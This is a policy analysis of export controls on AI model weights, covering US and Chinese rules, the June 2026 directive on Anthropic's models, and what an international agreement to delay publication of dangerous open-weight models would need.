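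The developer can send the weights to someone abroad, such as a customer with a data centre in Dubai, who then has a working copy. It can keep the weights at home and let people abroad query the model, so only questions and answers cross the border. Or it can publish the weights for people in every country to download.

Publishing a model shares the most, since it gives everyone the weights. But export law is usually most lenient about publishing, because the publication exemption leaves information already available to the public outside export control. This makes sense for a textbook, since a government gains little by forbidding a shop to mail abroad a book that foreigners can read in a library.

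In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese developer Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, on its Entity List, so an American company needs a licence to send it technology covered by export law. But the exemption lets an American company post its model weights on Hugging Face without a licence, and Z.ai can download them there like anyone else.

American and Chinese rules have treated the three acts as follows.

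| Rules | Sending weights abroad | Letting a foreigner query a hosted model | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI Diffusion rule (2025, withdrawn) | Licence for closed models trained with over 10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| US, June 2026 directive (lifted) | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence for the same two models | Did not arise, since Anthropic kept the weights |
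| US, general rules | No licence for most countries and recipients | Disputed, but normally no licence | Outside export law |
| China, draft catalogue | Licence for the largest or best models, automatic on a company's own cloud abroad | Not an export | Automatic licence for a first release, none afterwards |
| China, interim registration | Registration for technologies in the draft | Not among the cases listed | Registration |

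### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States first tried to impose a general control on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion rule mainly rationed chips by country, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations.

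A developer needed a licence to send such weights to almost any country. There was an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries, and the department expected to refuse most other applications.

The rule did not cover any published weights. The department thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, and it knew of no published model trained with 10^26 operations. The rule also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreigner who couldn't get the closed model could download something better.

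That second exclusion made the length of the control depend on the capability lag. If open-weight models were six months behind, the control would have covered each leading closed model for about its first six months. A Chinese developer could also have ended the control on an American company's model by publishing a strong enough model of its own.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would hold back innovation and damage relations with the dozens of countries placed in a lower tier. Those complaints were mostly about chips, but the administration dropped the control on weights too. Weights then came under the general rules, which let an American company send unlisted technology to most of the world without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, some military and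 weapons uses, and organisations on the Entity List.

### The directive of 12 June

Thirteen months later, the Commerce Secretary cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending Anthropic a letter, without using a published threshold. Under the letter, as Khawam (2026) describes it in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic needed a licence to export the two models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model.

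American export rules allow the Commerce Department to tell a single company by letter that an item now needs a licence. It did this to Nvidia in 2022, before it published any rule on AI chips. A letter takes effect at once, with no draft or public comment, which is useful in an emergency. It also lets the department act without giving its reasons in public, and Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

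Accounts of the wording differ slightly. Anthropic's announcement referred to "foreign nationals", while Khawam uses "foreign person", the usual term in export law. An Indian engineer with permanent residence in the United States is a foreign national but, under the export rules, generally not a foreign person. A company would need to know which term applied before deciding which of its staff to lock out.

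Anthropic cut off Americans too, although the letter did not require it. Khawam explains that the company did this because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the United States.

The problem was worse for business customers. Suppose a bank in Chicago builds an assistant on Fable 5 and staff in Mumbai use it too. Every request reaches Anthropic with the bank's access key and doesn't identify the person who typed it. Greenberg Traurig adds that companies embed models in internal tools and autonomous agents, which send requests automatically. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed its customers to check the nationality of everyone whose work might reach the model, a check Anthropic itself did not have for the general public.

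The Commerce Department lifted the directive on 30 June, after 18 days. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government centre, listed the withdrawal among its main items the following week. Anthropic added a filter against the jailbreak and promised the government early access to its future models, which the June executive order had left voluntary. The government therefore obtained a promise it had no general power to demand, in return for lifting a restriction imposed under export law.

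### Whether a query is an export

American law defines an export as sending or transmitting an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. Including it stops a company from avoiding a licence requirement by showing controlled blueprints to a foreign engineer in Texas.

A query doesn't fit either part of the definition well. The weights stay in the data centre, and the user receives an answer that reveals almost nothing about them. From 2009, the Commerce Department advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use computing power remotely was not in itself an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law may not cover remote access, although legislators sometimes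 pass laws to settle a doubt.

The government's best argument is that some of a model's answers are themselves exports. If a foreigner asks for an exploit and the model writes one, working code crosses the border, and American rules already control some technology for building hacking tools. A large enough collection of answers can also pass on part of the model's ability through distillation. But the directive applied to everyone, and an argument about particular answers doesn't explain why a Canadian who wants help with a novel needs a licence.

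The department can also restrict Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programmes or intelligence services, even if nothing is exported. This power applies only when there is a link to such a programme or service, and most of Anthropic's foreign customers plainly had none.

The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because some of them may handle weights or code, and for them the comparison with blueprints is fair. For ordinary users, the case against calling a query an export seems stronger, but the directive ended before any court ruled on the question. It may stay open for a long time, because a company in Anthropic's position has good reason to comply first and argue later when the same department decides on its future licences.

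China Trade News (2026) had already warned Chinese exporters in February that the United States was shifting the focus of its export controls from goods crossing borders to the "remote accessibility" of technology.

### Licensing publication, and free speech

The US government would have to narrow the publication exemption before it could require a licence for publishing weights. It did something similar in the 1990s, when it required licences for putting strong encryption software on the internet, even though doing so would have made the software public.

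Those rules led to lawsuits under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

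That reasoning is harder to apply to weights. Programmers can read source code, but nobody reads a terabyte of numbers, and most people download a model to use it. A court could therefore treat weights more like a machine than a text. But researchers also publish weights to communicate a result that others can examine, and the First Amendment protects music and abstract painting, which have no literal message either.

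Even if weights count as speech, courts may accept a restriction aimed at what a file does rather than what it expresses. They are most suspicious of rules that require an official's approval before publication, and they usually want the official to decide quickly and a judge to be able to review the decision soon after. A narrow rule for models with a demonstrated ability to do great harm would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. A letter with no public reasons, like the one Anthropic received, would have a much smaller chance if it stopped a company from publishing weights.

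The American exemption covers only material available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Some open-weight licences come close to such a restriction. Amazon's licence for Ergo limits who may sell the use of the model but lets anyone pass on the file, so Ergo probably still counts as published. A model whose licence forbade passing on the file would not qualify, even if half a million people had downloaded it.

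### Chinese developers and the Entity List

None of this applies to weights that a Chinese company publishes from China, so some in Washington have proposed adding more Chinese AI developers to the Entity List.

Z.ai's record is the best available evidence of what that would achieve. Since its listing, the company has published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both among the strongest open-weight models at hacking. A listing restricts what a company can receive from Americans, not what it publishes, and an American who downloads GLM-5.3 exports nothing.

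Listing can still hurt a developer by making American chips and equipment harder to get and scaring off suppliers wary of the legal risk. It is less suited to punishing distillation. If a query isn't an export, an American company may not be breaking the rule when it sells a listed developer ordinary access to a hosted model. The developers that Anthropic accused were using false accounts anyway.

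The proposals have moved slowly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to another issue of the Shenzhen bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that by October the United States had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and had imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged trade-secret theft, which Beijing called a "so-called issue". China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States revoke both measures. Xinhua does not name the companies or the legal power behind the sanctions, so it is unclear from its report whether any other developer has joined Z.ai on the Entity List.

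### Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published their own proposal on 16 October 2026. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

A model's weights would be restricted, meaning that exporting them would need a licence, if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten best in the world. The withdrawn American rule used the same 10^26 threshold.

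A test based on a fixed number of operations becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by three quarters each year, a model as good as one trained with 10^26 operations would need only a quarter as many a year later, and would fall below the test's threshold. The top-ten test adjusts as models improve, but it needs a ranking, and rankings differ, as they did for Kimi K3.

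The draft also covers more than model weights. According to MOFCOM's question-and-answer document, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), companies could not export technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would need a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The ministry says that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and that it must not reach non-state groups. Anthropic gave much the same reason for restricting Mythos.

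For hosted models, the ministry asks whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreigners who use a Chinese model through a programming interface, an app, a website or online software wouldn't require a licence, because the technology stays in China. Installing the model on servers abroad would require one, since that moves the technology out of the country. The licence could be automatic if the servers belong to the Chinese company's own cloud or the risk is otherwise fairly easy to control.

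China therefore decided in advance, and the other way, the question that the June directive left unsettled. China wants to keep the technology from leaving the country, while the US government was worried about what users could do with Fable 5. A rule about transfers can exempt hosted access because the operator keeps the weights. A government worried about misuse has less reason to exempt it, although operators can best catch misuse when they host the model themselves.

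The ministry also exempts lightweight deployment on a user's own device from the controls, presumably with small models on phones in mind. This exception could matter more than it seems, because such deployment still gives the user a copy of the model, and developers keep finding ways to fit larger models onto smaller machines.

### Whether a first open release would need a licence

Once the catalogue takes effect, a developer will need a licence to publish the weights of a restricted model, but will normally get it automatically. MOFCOM lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would qualify for automatic licensing, and says this would allow export more or less on filing. The exclusion for public technology covers only technology that is already public when someone exports it.

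So a developer would file its notice, receive the licence and publish. After that, a company could pass the same weights to a client in Brazil without a licence, because they would already be public. American law does not require a notice or licence before publication. It treats published material as outside export control, whoever publishes it.

An automatic licence saves considerable time. Under the ordinary procedure for restricted technology, the authorities have 30 working days to decide on an application before the parties can begin substantive negotiations, and they examine the contract afterwards. But automatic licensing still gives the ministries advance notice of every important release and a process through which they could start refusing permission. Making an automatic licence discretionary would be much easier than introducing a new licence requirement.

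The outright ban on exporting malicious-code technology may matter more. General models such as GLM-5.3 can also write exploits. If the ministries decided that a general model skilled enough at this contained the banned technology, its developer could not publish it under an automatic licence. If they applied the entry only to specialised attack tools, most of the dangerous ability in open-weight models could still be published. It is unclear from the ministry's document which reading is intended, and this is the uncertainty in the Chinese draft that most affects the value of metered access elsewhere.

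### Registration, and the debate in Beijing

Companies already have to register before exporting anything on the draft list. The duty began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It also covers exports that the company had begun but not finished. The company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, then report who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. These details are much easier to give for a contract than for a model that anyone anywhere can download for free.

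Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for both open release and overseas licensing, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it has yet to release. The announcement requires companies to register but sets out no decision for the ministries to make, so some English-language reports, including AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), overstated this by describing it as state approval. The same account said that companies could carry on commercially "as usual", as quoted in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

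The draft followed months of closed-door talks. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported in July that the commerce ministry had been leading the talks since June, and that participants included the state planning agency and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. On the day the draft came out, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* whether this was the end of large open Chinese models.

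The draft is much closer to the lenient end for open releases. The state-affiliated account pointed out that the ministry had described what it would not control in more detail than what it would, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The founder of a Chinese startup told Cailian Press that smaller companies had previously had to guess where the limits were and had held back abroad to be safe. A clear rule could increase such companies' exports.

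TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November, less than three weeks into the registration period, that Moonshot had put its flagship model on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", or about three trillion parameters, well above the draft's two trillion. The release shows that the interim rules don't stop a model of that size from being released, but it doesn't show how the ministries would treat one after the catalogue takes effect.

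Comments closed on 15 November. Six days later, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, praised the Moonshot release and reported more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. It did not mention the catalogue. It argued that companies can still earn money from open models by running them in the cloud, and that developing countries gain cheap access to advanced abilities. The ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty continued.

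The article suggests that the party still wants credit for openness. This fits the view that Beijing is gaining the power to restrict releases but doesn't yet want to use it. Beijing could change its mind if someone used a Chinese open-weight model in a serious attack on China, or if Chinese developers took the lead and had more to lose by giving their work away.

### One model under both systems

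Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.2 trillion parameters using 4 × 10^25 operations, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so training them takes fewer operations than their size suggests. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. With N at 200 billion and D at 33 trillion, the total is about 4 × 10^25.

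If the developer is in Hangzhou, the draft restricts the model because it has more than two trillion parameters, even though it used only 40% of the number of operations set in the first test. Selling a copy to a telephone company in Malaysia would need an ordinary licence. Running the model for that customer on the developer's own servers in Malaysia could qualify for an automatic licence. Serving it from China would not need a licence.

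The developer could also publish the weights under an automatic licence, and the Malaysian company could then download them for free. A private sale to one known buyer would therefore face a stricter check than releasing the weights to everyone. A developer that expected a refusal might even publish the weights instead, though it would lose the revenue from the sale.

A smaller version with 1.9 trillion parameters would fall below both numerical limits, so the draft would cover it only if it was one of the world's ten best models. Removing some parameters might reduce its ability only slightly.

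If the developer is in California, the Diffusion rule would not have covered the model, because training it took fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the general rules, the developer can normally sell a copy to the Malaysian company, serve it from the United States or publish the weights without a licence. But if the model were as good at hacking as Fable 5, a letter from the Commerce Department could immediately require a licence for sales and possibly for queries, whatever the model's size.

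The two systems differ most in predictability. The Chinese developer can work out most of its legal position from the draft before it starts training, while the American one has more freedom but may learn of a restriction three days after launch. Neither system has a published test of whether a model could do serious harm, and size and training effort are only rough guides to that. GLM-5.3, for example, is good at hacking, yet its memory requirement suggests it has far fewer than two trillion parameters.

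### Where export controls can still work

Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, which are stages that everyone has to pass through and an official can watch.

A government can control a model's weights before they are published, when a few people in one company hold them. If it has legal power over the company, it can require tests, a delay or a licence. After publication, it would have to pursue millions of copies. The Chinese draft would require an automatic licence at this stage before publication, while American law does not restrict publication. A government can also control a private transfer of weights to a named customer, since the transfer has a sender, a recipient and usually a contract.

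Computing power is scarcer than files, so controls on chips can limit who trains a leading model, and checks on rented servers can limit who runs a very large one, as long as running it requires such servers. A government could also restrict hosted access for named organisations with a record of abuse. This would avoid much of what went wrong in June, because an operator can check its customers against a list of a few hundred names but can't establish the nationality of the person behind every request.

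The most serious objection is that these points lie in different countries. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so requiring an American licence for publication would not affect most of the supply and would handicap developers such as Amazon. A strict Chinese licence would have more effect today, but American and European developers could later release models to replace the Chinese ones. Either country would put itself at a disadvantage by restricting publication, and the other could undo the benefit by allowing it.

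Foreign availability also weakens controls on private transfers. Once an equally good model is free to download, refusing to send a closed one to Malaysia withholds little from anyone there. The Diffusion rule allowed for this by lifting controls on closed models that open ones had overtaken, and such a control can at best last until open models catch up.

Controls at the right point can also fail because people distrust whoever operates them. The June directive acted on a hosted model, whose operator can cut users off, and it worked within hours. But it shut out allies and hospitals along with any attackers, over a weakness that Anthropic considered narrow, and foreign customers learned that one letter could end their access. A licensing system with a published threshold, stated reasons and a deadline would do less of this damage. It would respond more slowly to a sudden discovery, so a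 government might still want to keep the power to send a letter, with the order lapsing after a short time unless officials justify it.

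## What an international agreement would have to contain

If nine developers hold back a dangerous model and a tenth publishes an equivalent one, everyone can download it. An agreement to delay such releases would have to cover every developer able to build such a model, and nearly all of those are in the United States or China. At a minimum, it would need a common threshold for dangerous abilities, common tests, a fixed delay, protection against theft, a way to check compliance, a response to violations, and something in return for countries that give up open models.

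### One publisher is enough

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three ways in which individual efforts can combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. The efforts may add up. The result may depend only on the largest effort, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine. Or it may depend only on the smallest, as when each household on an island maintains a stretch of sea wall and the flood comes over the lowest stretch.

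Holding back weights keeps an ability from the public only until the first developer publishes a model that has it, however long the others wait.

Suppose ten developers could each publish such a model, and each independently holds back with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If each holds back with probability 0.99, the chance rises to 0.90, but with thirty developers it falls to 0.74. As training costs fall, more developers can publish such a model, so a voluntary arrangement among companies becomes less reliable even if no company becomes less careful.

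Governments can improve these odds by reducing the number of independent decisions. If two governments each control five of the ten developers and each keeps its promise with probability 0.9, restraint holds with probability 0.81. This is a strong reason for states to make an agreement. But once one company publishes, the others have little reason to keep waiting.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. A household that neglects its own wall gets flooded, so it can't rely on its neighbours' work. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed that people free-ride least under this rule. But neglecting a wall saves a household only some effort, whereas a developer that publishes its weights gains users, reputation and influence. The economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007)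 sorts global public goods by the cooperation they need, with separate chapters on weakest links and on "mutual restraint", in which states agree on what not to do. An agreement on weights would have features of both.

### Whether each side would hold back if sure of the other

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither broke it. Barrett (1999) notes that cooperation fails without a central authority if the parties face this choice only once. In an assurance game, each side would keep the agreement if it were sure the other would.

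Which of these describes the United States and China depends on the ability. Let h be the harm a country suffers once criminals anywhere can download the ability, and let g be what the country gains in customers and influence if it alone publishes. Suppose each country gains g/2 if both publish. If the other country publishes, the harm happens anyway, so a country is better off by g/2 if it publishes too. If the other country holds back, publishing is worth g − h and holding back is worth zero.

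| Harm compared with gain | Situation | What would make restraint hold |
|---|---|---|
| h below g/2 | Both countries prefer open release | Nothing, since neither wants restraint |
| h between g/2 and g | Prisoner's dilemma | Penalties or payments |
| h above g | Assurance game | Confidence that the other will comply |

Even in an assurance game, a country needs some confidence that the other side will comply before it holds back. If p is the probability that the other side complies, g is the gain and h is the harm, holding back is better when p/(1 − p) exceeds (g/2)/(h − g). The greater the harm relative to the gain, the less trust an agreement requires. If the harm is only a quarter greater than the gain, p has to be above two thirds, but if the harm is twice the gain, p only has to be above one third.

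This suggests that the two countries could agree on models that help make pathogens or attack power grids, but not on models that write good office software. China's commerce ministry and Anthropic have given similar reasons for restricting hacking tools, which is some evidence that agreement on the first kind is possible. Both countries also depend on vulnerable software. But a government might want to publish a model with an ability that it expects to hurt its rival more than itself.

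The gain g also differs between the countries. Leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so a ban on publishing dangerous weights would cost them little and might remove cheap competitors. Chinese companies would lose one of their main ways of winning customers abroad. The same rule could therefore be an assurance game for the United States and a prisoner's dilemma for China. If so, China would need compensation as well as reassurance.

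How governments see the harm can also change suddenly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to relatively quick cooperation between rivals, and suggest that a terrorist attack using AI could have the same effect. They also point out that for some risks, a country that complies alone puts itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger.

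An agreement to limit publishing has one advantage over an agreement to limit development: no military has to give anything up, because a government can keep using a model that it forbids its companies to publish. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is an argument against stopping development, but it is a much weaker argument against keeping finished weights off the internet.

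### What one company can achieve alone

Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 is a test of unilateral restraint, though in training rather than publication. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

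Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, and its competitors did not have to wait. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, modeled the effect of this delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

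Measures that slow research directly have a larger effect in the same kind of model. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered capping the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable.

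| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait, for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year to runaway self-improvement |

All of these estimates come from one organisation or use its model, which assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. They are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. Even the waits have limited effect, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

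One country's restraint can still slow the others. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Open-weight developers that copy closed models would slow down for the same reason, by an amount that depends on how much they rely on copying.

A country that slows down alone uses up its lead. Amodei estimates that models from Anthropic and its American rivals are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage without China's cooperation. However long it lasts, a slowdown by a company that publishes no weights can't stop others from publishing theirs.

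### A threshold and common tests

The Centre for Future Generations found in 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A shared threshold is the most basic part of an agreement because without one the parties can't say what counts as a violation.

The threshold could be an amount of training computation, which is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but experts disagree widely about the amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. These proposals aim to stop development rather than publication, but a thousandfold range suggests that computation is a poor guide to danger. Any fixed limit will also become outdated as algorithms improve.

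Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one part of a larger scheme but warn that developers could game it. For example, a developer could build a highly capable model that never used the letter Z, which would worsen its perplexity on ordinary text but make it hardly less dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining.

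The threshold for publication is better defined by what a model can do. The definition would have to state the task, the tools allowed, the number of attempts and the effort a tester may spend on removing safeguards. For example, an agreement could cover any model that a skilled team can get to complete a specified network attack in at least one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 would have met that standard in July 2026, with one success in ten attempts at a simulated attack.

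Developers would have to run the tests before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a case that shows why every developer should face the same tests. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory problems in biology. Leading models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were already public, did about as well. OpenAI's decision to publish therefore mattered less than it would have if the other companies had faced the same test and the same rule.

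Chinese and American developers would be reluctant to hand unpublished models to each other's national testing institutes. Each country could instead run a shared set of tests at home, and the other could repeat them once the weights are public. Repeating the tests would expose a false report, but too late to prevent the release. For models close to the threshold, foreign inspectors could watch the tests at the developer's site without taking a copy of the model.

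Anyone who downloads the published model can easily check that it is the one the institute tested. The institute computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes, and downloaders compare it with the hash of their own copy. Baker and colleagues describe much of the problem of verifying compliance with AI rules as identifying which model, data and code a developer used, and that part is nearly solved for published weights.

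### The length of the delay, and protection against theft

During the delay, vetted defenders would use the new ability to repair their systems. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out what such a period has to accomplish. Defenders must have their protection in place before serious attackers obtain an equivalent model some other way, and before the developer publishes. Suppose defenders need 1/μ years on average, attackers need 1/λ years, and publication comes after τ years. If both waiting times are random with a constant rate, the probability that defenders finish first is

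μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The table below assumes, for illustration, that defenders take six months on average. The first row uses Commey's baseline figure for attackers, and the second assumes that attackers take twice as long.

| Attackers' average time to a substitute | Publication after 6 months | After 12 months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 years | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 2.1 years | 57% | 74% | 81% |

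A longer delay helps, but even a permanent ban fails almost a third of the time in the first row, because attackers can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use resold accounts. An agreement on publication therefore also needs rules against these methods. Each party could require minimum security for every model above the threshold, whether or not the developer plans to publish it, and help shut down resellers on its territory.

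A promise not to steal from each other would be much harder to keep, because both countries spy and neither could easily prove that it had stopped. They could more realistically agree that a state violates the agreement if it fails to prevent stolen weights from being published on its territory. This rule wouldn't stop espionage, but a state that keeps stolen weights secret does not give them to criminals.

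The agreement must also specify when the delay begins. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. If a six-month delay began when the first closed model crossed the threshold, it would often end before any open-weight developer had a model above the threshold to publish. If the delay began when each developer finished its own model, it would add six months to the existing lag. Chinese companies would then complain that they had to wait while American ones sold access to comparable models.

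A one-year delay, starting when the first developer crosses the threshold, would be a reasonable compromise. It would add about five or six months to the present lag and give every later developer the same date to plan for. The first developer would have to announce the crossing and give access to vetted defenders in all participating countries. Otherwise, Chinese banks and hospitals would gain nothing from the months in which Chinese developers held back.

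A fixed end date for the delay suits hacking abilities better than biological ones, because biological defences take longer to build. For biological abilities, the parties could renew the restriction until they met a condition, such as every major DNA manufacturer checking its orders.

### Penalties and benefits

A party that breaks the agreement by publishing a dangerous model can't undo the damage, because everyone then has the model, including the countries that might punish the violation. Publishing another dangerous model in retaliation would hurt the retaliating country too. Penalties therefore have to deter violations, so the parties must know them in advance.

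The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is Barrett's main example of penalties that worked. Once enough countries had signed, members restricted trade with those that refused. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) explains that this discouraged free-riding and reassured each member that the others would comply. Developing countries also received money for switching to other chemicals, according to *Prisoners to me, me, me*, a Times Higher Education review of Barrett's work. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable sanctions and exempted more than 150 countries.

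Anomaly adds that substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals were cheap, while those for fossil fuels were not. Open models are also easier to replace for some users than for others. A hosted model is a good substitute for a firm that wants to summarise support calls, but a poor one for a government that wants a model nobody abroad can switch off. Countries that want to restrict open models must therefore offer more to those that would lose more.

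Trade penalties also deter a country only if it has something to lose. The United States already limits the chips that China can buy, so threatening to limit them would deter China less than it would deter a country with free access. A more effective arrangement would grant something new and withdraw it after a violation. Chips are the obvious candidate, but they would also help Chinese developers train stronger models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for keeping export controls while seeking coordination with China. If the United States does so, it will have to offer something else.

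*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three broad ways for rich countries with advanced AI to share its benefits. They could share access to finished models, the money that AI earns, or the resources for developing models, such as chips and data. The paper suggests tying access to compliance with safety rules, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join an agreement.

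Access to hosted models fits this agreement best because it lets people use a model without receiving its weights. Chips and training methods could help a country build the models that the agreement restricts. Money carries little of this risk, but voters might not accept large payments to a foreign competitor. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing benefits may be redundant if the market would spread them anyway, and that powerful states could use the benefits to coerce weaker ones.

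Coercion is the more serious concern after June 2026, when the US government ended foreigners' access to two models with one letter. Few governments would give up open models in exchange for access that could be ended this way. The agreement would have to list the grounds for cutting a country off, require notice, and let someone other than the supplying government decide whether those grounds applied. Having an operator inside the receiving country run the models could offer further protection, but it would also create more copies of the weights for thieves to target.

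The most valuable concession might be a guarantee that countries can keep publishing and downloading every model below the threshold, and it might require no sacrifice. Most users of open models would then lose very little. The guarantee would also protect them against a government that wanted to extend the restrictions for commercial reasons.

The parties would also need a way to handle ambiguous cases, such as a state claiming that a model leaked when it had allowed the release. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and the parties could make refusal itself a violation. An AI agreement could do the same, and could also require a state that suffers a leak to notify the others within hours so defenders can prepare.

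### What monitoring of computing power could show

Most proposals for checking AI agreements begin with chips, because large training runs need large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that chips in monitored sites are not used for anything forbidden. They think tracking new chips is feasible because very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of those processors.

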